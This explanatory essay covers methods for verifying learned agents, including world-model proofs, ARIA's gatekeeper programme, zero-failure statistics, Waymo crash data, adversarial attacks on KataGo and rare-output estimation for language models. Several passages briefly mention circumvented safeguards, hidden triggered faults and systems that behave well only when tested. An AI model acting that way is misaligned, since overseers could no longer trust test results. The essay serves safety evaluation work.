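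### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes world models as a general basis for AI safety. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, the proposal allows an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation.

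Their world model also has to handle uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. For example, the tester in the warehouse may have no idea how often a worker will suddenly turn round. A cautious model then allows every movement up to a top speed, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

The case for this approach starts with the limits of testing. Testers can miss a serious fault, and an attacker can hide one so well that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date, for example if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

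Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel surely helped too, but the comparison is fair in one respect, because an engineer who calculates a bridge's load has to write down assumptions that others can dispute.

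The strongest argument for the design is that anyone can check the proof, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the developer or understand the agent's network. The remaining questions are whether the world model is right and whether the specification covers what people care about.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. The programme also originally aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that controls what the AI may do.

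ARIA has since changed much of this. Dalrymple stopped the second part shortly before applications closed. He explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million for that part to the tools and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

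The applications have also changed. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls a physical system such as a warehouse vehicle. Existing first-phase projects will continue to their planned end, but the programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature.

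ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for physical agents are impossible. But the main demonstrations will now come from a field where the world model is unusually easy to write, because programming languages and processors come with detailed specifications of what each instruction does. There is no comparable specification for how warehouse workers behave.

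### A model too complex to check

A learned world model may be as hard to check as the agent it is used to test. To judge a capable agent, the model has to predict the results of whatever the agent might do, including actions that no tester thought of. In an open environment, this seems to require a large learned network, and the tester then has two networks that nobody can check instead of one. This conflict arises in practice in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), where the model must be expressive enough to capture how camera images vary, yet compact enough for a verifier.

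The usual reply is that many properties need only a narrow model. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires only that the model cover the effects relevant to the specification. For the speed rule, a useful model needs little more than the distance to the nearest person, the vehicle's speed and a top walking speed. It may also exaggerate what people can do, for example by letting them change direction instantly. The proof still holds for real people, who can do less, but the vehicle will slow down more often than necessary.

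This reply works well for collisions, temperatures, doses and other quantities with known physical limits, but less well for a broad requirement such as "the vehicle causes no harm". If the vehicle parks in front of a fire exit, a model that contains only distances and speeds cannot represent the problem. The operator can add a second narrow model for exits, but only if someone has thought of exits first.

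A model that covers only distances also leaves out the camera. The vehicle sets its speed from pixels, so a proof about the whole vehicle has to include a description of the images it may receive.

### Two doors

Before simplifying a simulator, the tester has to know which details they can remove without changing the test. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem mathematically in *AI in a vat*. Their title refers to an old thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain can't tell that it has no body. Similarly, an agent knows its surroundings only through its actions and their outcomes. If two simulators give every sequence of outcomes the same probability after every sequence of actions, no agent, however capable, can tell them apart.

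Many different simulators can pass this test. At one extreme, a simulator can store everything that has happened and calculate the next outcome from that record. Rosas and colleagues prove that such a model always exists, but its memory grows without limit. At the other extreme is a model with as few states as possible, which is harder to interpret.

As a small example, suppose that the vehicle arrives in a hall with two doors, each of which may be open or closed. It sees both doors, drives to one of them and finds it open or closed, and then the hall resets. An ordinary model needs four states, one for each combination. A smaller model can manage with three ("both closed", "only left open" and "only right open") if it represents the fourth combination as

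both open = only left open + only right open − both closed

The weights add up to 1, as probabilities should. The chance that the left door is open is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the same holds for the right door, so the model correctly predicts everything the vehicle can experience. But when both doors are open, the model gives the state "both closed" a probability of −1. A tester can't interpret a state with negative probability or draw it at random. With ordinary probabilities, three states aren't enough, because no average of the other three combinations makes both doors certain to be open.

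Rosas and colleagues prove that, in general, allowing such negative "quasi-probabilities" makes compression more efficient but the model harder to interpret. They conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose. A tester who wants to run millions of simulated shifts may prefer the compact model, while an auditor who has to judge whether the model is right needs states they can interpret.

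The three-state model can still mislead the operator. Suppose a draught through two open doors sets off an alarm in the office, where the vehicle can't detect it. The model gives the alarm a probability of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, although it is certain to ring. The model perfectly predicts what the vehicle observes but is wrong about the one event the operator cares about. Rosas and colleagues let the outcomes include a reward signal as well as what the agent observes. A tester should likewise add every rule violation to the outcomes, whether or not the vehicle can perceive it. In the hall, this brings the smallest model back to four states.

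Some simulators can also run backwards, which would help an investigator trace a simulated accident to its causes. Rosas and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a simulator can run backwards.

### From one in a million to one in a hundred

No real simulator gives exactly the same probabilities as the warehouse, so the tester needs to know how much the difference matters. Let S be the probability that the vehicle breaks the rule during a simulated shift and R the probability that it does so during a real one. Let D be the total-variation distance between simulated and real shifts. The probability of a violation can't differ between them by more than D, so

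R ≤ S + D

Suppose that a proof or a very long series of runs puts S at one in a million, and that D is 0.01. The real probability of a violation is then at most 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. In a warehouse with ten vehicles and one shift a day, a probability of one in a million would mean about one violation every 270 years. The bound guarantees only that violations occur no more often than about once every ten days on average. Lowering S further hardly helps, because even S = 0 leaves a bound of 0.01.

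The bound can't be improved without further information. Suppose a school class tours the building in 1 per cent of real shifts, the vehicle breaks the rule on every tour, and the simulator contains no children. If everything else matches, D is 0.01 and the real probability of breaking the rule is almost exactly 0.01.

A distance of 0.01 is also very optimistic for a whole shift. In the worst case, the differences at each step add up, much as in the simulation lemma, so with 288,000 decisions in a shift, the difference per step would have to stay below about 35 in a billion. The tester can't easily measure D from recordings either. To show that D is below one in a million, they would have to rule out a one-in-a-million event that the simulator never produces, which takes millions of real shifts.

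If the runs include camera images, D will usually be close to 1, because a program can learn to tell generated images from real ones. This matters if an agent might behave differently in tests. An agent that is equally likely to be in the simulator or the real world can guess correctly which one it is in up to (1 + D)/2 of the time, which is 50.5 per cent for D = 0.01 and nearly 100 per cent for D close to 1. For the speed rule, the tester need only compare the movements of the vehicle and the people, since a violation depends on nothing else. D is then smaller, but still hard to establish.

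A limit on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities gives a better bound, if the tester can justify it. If no kind of shift is more than ten times as common in reality as in the simulator, an event with a simulated probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000 in the warehouse. This bound fails if something can happen in the warehouse that never happens in the simulator. Testers therefore have good reason to make unusual events, such as school tours, much more common in the simulator than in reality.

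The narrow, exaggerated model offers another solution. If the verifier proves that no run within the model breaks the rule, a violation can happen only in a shift where something occurs that the model doesn't allow, such as somebody running at 3 m/s. If a fraction η of shifts include such an event, then R ≤ η. The operator can estimate η from the ceiling scanners, without waiting for an accident. Ammann lists similar monitoring among the aims of the ARIA programme, in which a program checks whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model of the environment.

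All of these figures apply to one version of the agent. A new version may drive to places that the old one avoided, where the simulator has little data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It later finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model's training data didn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier should keep comparing the model with the world while the agent learns, and mark such routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, not yet a finished method. He notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume fixed data or fully explored surroundings.

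### Proofs with a learned camera

Researchers can include the camera in a proof by replacing it with a network that generates images from a short description of the scene. The verifier then treats the image network and the agent as one long network that takes this description as input. Researchers don't have to define which pixel patterns are realistic, because the verifier considers only images that the image network can generate.

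Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on two networks that steer a simulated car. The larger one, ResNet18, usually has about 11 million parameters. Parameshwaran and Wang trained an autoencoder to compress images of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers and used its decoder in place of the camera. They then marked out regions of this eight-dimensional space, such as the one that corresponds to right turns, and used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the network steers right for every image the decoder can generate from that region.

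The verifier proved all five properties for both networks on clean images, in less than a second each. With changes in brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. Proofs that started from the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds, roughly seven to eleven times as long as the matching proofs with the decoder.

These proofs concern single steering commands, so they don't show that the car stays on the road. They also cover only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its decoded version changes the steering by at most a small amount, but an engineer can measure this only on the images available. One of their formulas selects the images for each region by the network's output. If they built the regions that way, the network already steered correctly on every image that defined them, and the proof mostly covers the space between those images.

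Akinwande and colleagues go further and prove that a simulated car stops in time. The car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another controls the brakes. The verifier must follow this loop for up to 238 steps. It divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tries to determine for each cell whether the car stops in time.

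The colour image model has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train. Its inputs are distance, speed and the sun's height. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for an earlier image generator with 3.86 million parameters. The larger network may have been at a disadvantage because it may have learned from different scenes; its developers haven't published its training images. Regardless of image quality, its size made the verification problem too big for the graphics card's memory.

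The table compares the results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak, who published the benchmark in 2025. A cell counts as unsafe if the search finds at least one starting point in it that leads to a collision.

| Image model | Parameters | Verification by | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 430,000 | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
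| Greyscale | 430,000 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 28,591 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

We can learn little about the networks from most of the unsafe cells. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s every second, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32 per cent of the starting points. Nearly all of the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the researchers hadn't yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

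Bounds carried forward from a cell get wider with every step, so Akinwande and colleagues also work backwards from the collision to calculate which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward and backward sets share no states at some step in between, the cell is safe. This settled 4,216 of the 4,677 safe cells for the colour model.

The choice of inputs makes it clear which conditions the proof covers. It covers every height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead, but not rain or a dirty lens. The older image generators vary their pictures with random numbers that have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions a proof about them covers.

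The more accurate distance estimator was again harder to verify. With a budget of 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for an estimator with 98,000 parameters and an average error of 38 cm. For a larger estimator of a different type, with 1.73 million parameters and an average error of 17 cm, it proved only 10. Part of the difference comes from the type of network, since the verifier proved 55 cells for a small estimator of the second type.

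The smaller estimator, the brake controller and the image model have about 250,000 parameters in total. The warehouse vehicle's world model has 800 times as many parameters, the vehicle's camera images have 16 times as many values, and its obstacles move. The proofs also don't cover a real camera, because the image model was trained on pictures from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

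### Ranking agents by simulation

For an agent as large as the warehouse vehicle, running it in the simulator is the realistic option for now. The driverless taxi company Waymo has a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model, and robotics researchers use video world models to rank versions of a robot's policy. A tester using such a simulator should ask which kind of agreement with reality its developers measured.

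Suppose four versions of the vehicle complete 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of their deliveries in the simulator, and 60, 50, 45 and 30 per cent in the warehouse. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of figures is 0.98, but it overestimates every version's completion rate by 25 to 30 percentage points. An operator can use these results to choose the best version, but not to estimate how often deliveries fail. Four versions is also a small sample, since a random order would match the real one 1 time in 24.

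Agreement on deliveries is weak evidence that the simulator predicts violations of the speed rule correctly. If violations are rare, they barely affect the delivery rate, so a simulator can predict deliveries well without containing the situations in which violations happen. The tester would also have to compare near misses, such as how often the vehicle comes within 2.5 m of somebody at more than 1 m/s. These are common enough to count in both the simulator and the real world.

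Simulated failures are easier to use than simulated success rates. Akinwande and colleagues report that researchers working with two-armed robots have shown that failures found in world models can carry over to real machines. If the vehicle drives too fast past a simulated person, the tester can rebuild the scene on the closed track with a dummy and find out the same day whether the fault is real. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate on average for this, as long as enough of the failures it produces are real to justify the track time.

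## Measuring failure rates by trials

Staging a scene on the closed track shows what the vehicle does in that scene. To find out how often it breaks the speed rule in ordinary work, the operator can put vehicles into service and count the violations. This doesn't require inspecting the network, because the ceiling scanners record distances and speeds, and the arithmetic is the same for 200 parameters as for 200 million. The amount of driving needed depends on how rare the violations are.

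However, a count of failures supports only a failure rate under the conditions in which the vehicles drove. A claim about every case requires a proof, which covers each input in a stated set, including inputs that come up once in a century.

### A long time without a violation

Treat each hour of driving as a trial in which the vehicle breaks the rule with probability p. If the hours are independent, the chance of n hours without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator wants to rule out every p that would make such a clean record unlikely, and the usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

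n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n hours without a violation, the operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 3/n per hour. To support a claim of at most one violation per 100,000 hours, the fleet needs about 300,000 hours without a violation. A hundred vehicles that each run 16 hours a day would take about 188 days to log those hours. To support a claim of at most one violation per million eight-hour shifts, the same fleet would need 41 years.

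The 95 per cent is the chance that the test rejects a design that breaks the rule exactly once per 100,000 hours, not the chance that a vehicle that passes is safe. Such a design still passes 1 time in 20, so a builder who tests 20 of them without disclosing it can expect one to pass. A good vehicle can also fail. One that breaks the rule once per million hours, ten times better than required, has about a 26 per cent chance of a violation during the 300,000 hours.

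After one violation, supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 hours of testing in total. But an operator who extends the test only after a violation gives an unsafe vehicle another chance to pass. With one such extension, a vehicle exactly at the limit passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, so the operator should choose the stopping rule before the test begins.

### What has to stay the same

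The derivation multiplies the probabilities for separate hours, which is valid only if the hours are independent. The hundred vehicles run the same network, so they can all fail on the same morning if the workers get new jackets that the encoder doesn't recognise. For changes that affect the whole building, such as new lighting or a stocktake, 188 days of driving count as 188 trials, however many vehicles are running. The bound then allows a day with failures about once every 63 days.

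Conditions have to stay the same too. A test that runs from January to July doesn't cover the Christmas rush, when there are temporary staff and pallets in the aisles. The scanners can also miss violations. If they miss half, the bound on the true rate doubles.

The agent must not change either. Builders find this condition the hardest to accept because they like to retrain on the data that the test collects. If a fleet gets a new network every 30 days, it accumulates 48,000 hours per version. A month without violations then supports a claim of at most one violation per 16,000 hours, and the count starts again with the next version.

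An engineer can argue that a new version is similar enough to the old one for some of the old evidence to still apply, but that argument also needs evidence. Replaying old camera images through the new network shows where the two versions choose different actions, but not what would have happened next, because the people in the recordings were reacting to a vehicle driven by the old version.

### Driverless miles

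Driverless cars are the best-documented case of trying to establish safety by counting failures. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies the zero-failure bound to road deaths. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

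Waymo has now driven almost that far. On its safety page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

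The first row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even if the true average were nearly 9, chance could produce a count of 3, so the data support a reduction of at least about 85 per cent, provided the human figure is right. The human figure comes from police reports, which miss many crashes. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human figure in the last row to allow for this. Without this correction, the reduction in that row would still be about 74 per cent.

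The zero-failure bound helps interpret Waymo's figures for single cities. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, it drove 67.1 million miles, which puts its rate below 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, which puts its rate below 0.35. That limit is higher than the human rate of 0.22 there, so the Atlanta figure does not show an improvement.

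Waymo's comparison uses methods from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Nobody outside the industry can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

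The mileage is good evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured fewer people per mile than average drivers in the same places. It doesn't yet support a claim about deaths, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. That figure assumes no deaths, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another car hit him. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo writes that it hasn't driven enough to show a significant difference in fatal crashes.

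The record also combines data from many software releases, so it doesn't describe any single release. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether to release a new version, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The comparison excludes freeways and includes hardly any driving in snow. Remote staff also help the cars in confusing situations, so the record reflects the whole service rather than the network alone.

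In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars drive around construction sites. A tucson.com article found no crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction in the federal data, so a crash count would not have given Waymo a reason to pause the service there.

### A Go program with a blind spot

A low average failure rate can hide a situation in which the vehicle fails almost every time. Suppose the vehicle always drives too fast past a worker carrying a mirror, and it meets such a worker once in a million hours. The fleet would probably pass the 300,000-hour test, but anyone with a mirror could make the vehicle break the rule at will.

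KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had a weakness of this kind. This matters for model-based agents because KataGo plans by searching a tree of possible moves. The search uses the exact rules of the game, so errors in a learned dynamics network can't have caused the weakness. The networks that propose moves and estimate the chance of winning can still be wrong.

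Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query the copy's network but not read its parameters, and learned only from its own moves. The first version won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing couldn't change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

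They repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker, which took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but one of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

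Searching longer helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million positions searched per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72 per cent).

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The trained network beat the old attacker easily, until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer.

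| Defender | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
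| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All six rows show variants of the ring attack. Most of the defences made attacks less reliable or increased the computation they needed. One fresh attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096. A defended program did well against any attack it had already seen. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this sort might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

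People had used KataGo for years before this, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness, so even a large number of ordinary games was a poor way to find it.

A vehicle in a warehouse meets few people who want it to fail, unlike a program in a Go tournament. But its own planner can steer it into situations that expose a weakness if the reward or value predictor overrates those situations. The operator should therefore search for failures as well as count them. A program can vary where a simulated person stands, how fast they walk and when they step out, keep the cases in which the vehicle came closest to the person while moving fast, and vary those again. The tester then restages the worst cases on the track with a dummy.

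A search that finds no failures shows only that the method found none within its budget, and doesn't give a failure rate. After a repair, rerunning the old failures isn't enough, because every defended Go program would have passed that test. The tester needs to run a new search against the repaired vehicle.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling turns deliberately staged cases into a rate. Let P(x) be how often situation x occurs in ordinary work and Q(x) how often the tester stages it. The failure rate in ordinary work is then the average, over the staged trials, of

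P(x) / Q(x) if the vehicle fails, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose somebody steps out from behind a rack in one of every 10,000 aisle passes. The tester stages 1,000 such passes with a dummy, and the vehicle breaks the rule in 20. Each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000, so people stepping out cause about two violations per million passes. The operator would have to wait for about 10 million passes to see 20 of them in ordinary work. The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10,000, which has to come from the scanners, and it leaves out every kind of failure the tester didn't stage.

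In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in cases where they could check the answers. They fed random text from eight precisely defined sources to transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each network would choose a particular word or word fragment next. They used about 4.3 billion runs per source to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs. With so few, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

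Their importance sampling methods used the network's gradients to find inputs that made the chosen word more likely. Another approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any failures. Its main version splits the network's final activations in each run into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. An engineer could do something similar by pairing each of 1,000 recordings of people with each of 1,000 recordings of the vehicle's path. This gives wrong results if the two depend on each other, for instance because people step aside when they see the vehicle coming.

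Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling because it fails whenever the search fails. Their employer, ARC, hopes mechanistic estimates will eventually work in those cases.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the same problem at the rare end of the range, where importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method builds on splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones:

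P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 given level 1) · … · P(failure given the last level)

In a simulator, a tester could run 1,000 aisle passes, keep the 100 in which the vehicle came closest to a person while moving fast, and restart from those moments with new random movements. Six rounds that each keep a tenth of the runs reach one-in-a-million events with about 6,000 runs. Parulekar and Liu instead apply the idea to the network's activations. This requires fitting a model of how activations are distributed, and errors in that model carry over into the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better than extrapolation on two of the three networks and roughly as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates could do better, and a safety auditor would usually prefer an overestimate.

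Another option is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives every test question a score for how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of their rarity on the other axis. If one question in 100 scores above 1 and one in 1,000 above 2, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 5. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the probability that the worst of n new questions exceeds a danger level τ, which is

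1 − P(score ≤ τ)ⁿ

If 99.99 per cent of questions stay below the level, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 questions will exceed it. The warehouse operator could extrapolate in the same way from the smallest gaps between vehicles and people, but extrapolation only continues a trend already visible in the near misses. KataGo's ordinary games showed no such trend, and neither would the records of a vehicle that drives normally until it encounters a mirror.

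### A margin that holds on average

The operator may also want a safety margin around each prediction, which conformal prediction provides without any assumption about the network. Suppose an engineer draws 999 situations at random from the recordings, none of them used in training, and measures the error in the predicted distance to the nearest person after 15 steps. If the tenth largest error is 42 cm, the error in the next situation from the same source will be at most 42 cm with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

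If the new situation comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,000. It exceeds the tenth largest old error only if it is among the ten largest overall, which has a 1 per cent chance. The planner can therefore subtract 42 cm from every predicted distance. Rarer errors need more data, much as in the zero-failure bound. With 999 examples, no finite margin can be guaranteed with more than 99.9 per cent probability.

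The 99 per cent is an average over situations. Suppose 2 per cent of situations include a forklift, and the margin holds in 60 per cent of those and 99.8 per cent of the rest. The average is still 99 per cent, although the margin fails in two out of five situations with a forklift. For a vehicle that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, a 1 per cent failure rate also allows 360 bad predictions an hour, and these tend to come in a row because consecutive images are so alike.

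If the warehouse gets busier and forklifts appear in 20 per cent of situations, the margin fails about 8 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, even with the same network and the same 42 cm. The planner can also cause a shift, because it favours plans with overestimated distances, so the engineer has to measure errors on the plans it chooses. Once the vehicle keeps a wider margin, it drives differently and people react differently, which makes the old measurements slightly out of date.

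The engineer can calculate a separate margin for forklifts, but a 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 recorded encounters with them. The same method works for any group of situations that somebody has thought of. For the rest, a program can widen the margin whenever recent errors have exceeded it too often. This brings the long-run share of errors within the margin back to 99 per cent, but only after the vehicle has made those errors.

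## Putting the guarantee in a small component

The methods so far either examine the large model or count what the agent does with it. An operator can also try to build the system so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the large model. They can, for example, replace the planner with a small policy, write the world model as readable program code, or add a shield, a separate component that checks each command and replaces any that break a rule. Each approach still needs something that turns sensor readings into facts about the warehouse, and much of the remaining difficulty is in that step.

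### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation can also produce a decision tree instead of a smaller network. A reader can then follow each decision through a series of simple questions, such as whether the nearest person is closer than 4 m. Each path ends in a leaf that gives one action. Because each leaf covers a simple range of inputs, a program can check a rule about single actions by checking every leaf.

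A tree fitted only to a recording of what the network does makes small mistakes, which take the vehicle into situations the network never reached. The recording doesn't show what to do there. A procedure called DAgger collects the missing data by letting the tree control the vehicle. The engineer looks up what the network would have done in every situation the tree reached, fits a new tree to all the data so far, and repeats the process several times.

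VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, also gives each situation a weight. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write the weight as

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. The weight is large wherever the worst action would greatly reduce that total. In an empty aisle it hardly matters whether the vehicle steers slightly left or right, so a small tree can use its branches for situations with people in them. This works only if the reward reflects what the operator cares about, because the weight doesn't account for dangers that the reward leaves out.

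### How much reward the tree loses

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten trained networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves each. The table shows six of the ten, with input sizes from Kohler and colleagues.

| Task | Numbers in the input | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
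| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept nearly all the reward on most simple tasks but lost about half of it on the two tasks with running and walking robots. On LunarLander the tree did better than the network, possibly because the network had overfitted.

A tree with 1,024 leaves is explicit but tedious to read, so Ringer and Tokic prune the trees. Their program removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the policy again, and keeps the change only if the reward hasn't fallen too far. For CartPole, this left six leaves with no loss of reward. For a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the average reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to about 140 to 160 with around 120 leaves, then rose to 206.4 with 32. The rewards also varied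 widely between episodes, so an engineer can't assume that a slightly larger tree will perform better.

Pruning rarely used branches is risky for a safety rule. The branch that controls the vehicle when a child runs into the aisle might be needed only once a year, so removing it wouldn't measurably change the average reward. An engineer who prunes a tree for the warehouse should test each removal in staged emergencies as well as ordinary driving.

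Kohler and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. These nearly always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse than it on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose input has 180 numbers. The best type of policy varied by task, with a tiny network offering the best combination of simplicity and reward on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

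### Verifying the copy

Ringer and Tokic didn't formally verify their trees. Kohler and colleagues ran a verifier on 500 random queries per task, but only for the tiny networks, and found that verification time rose steeply with policy size.

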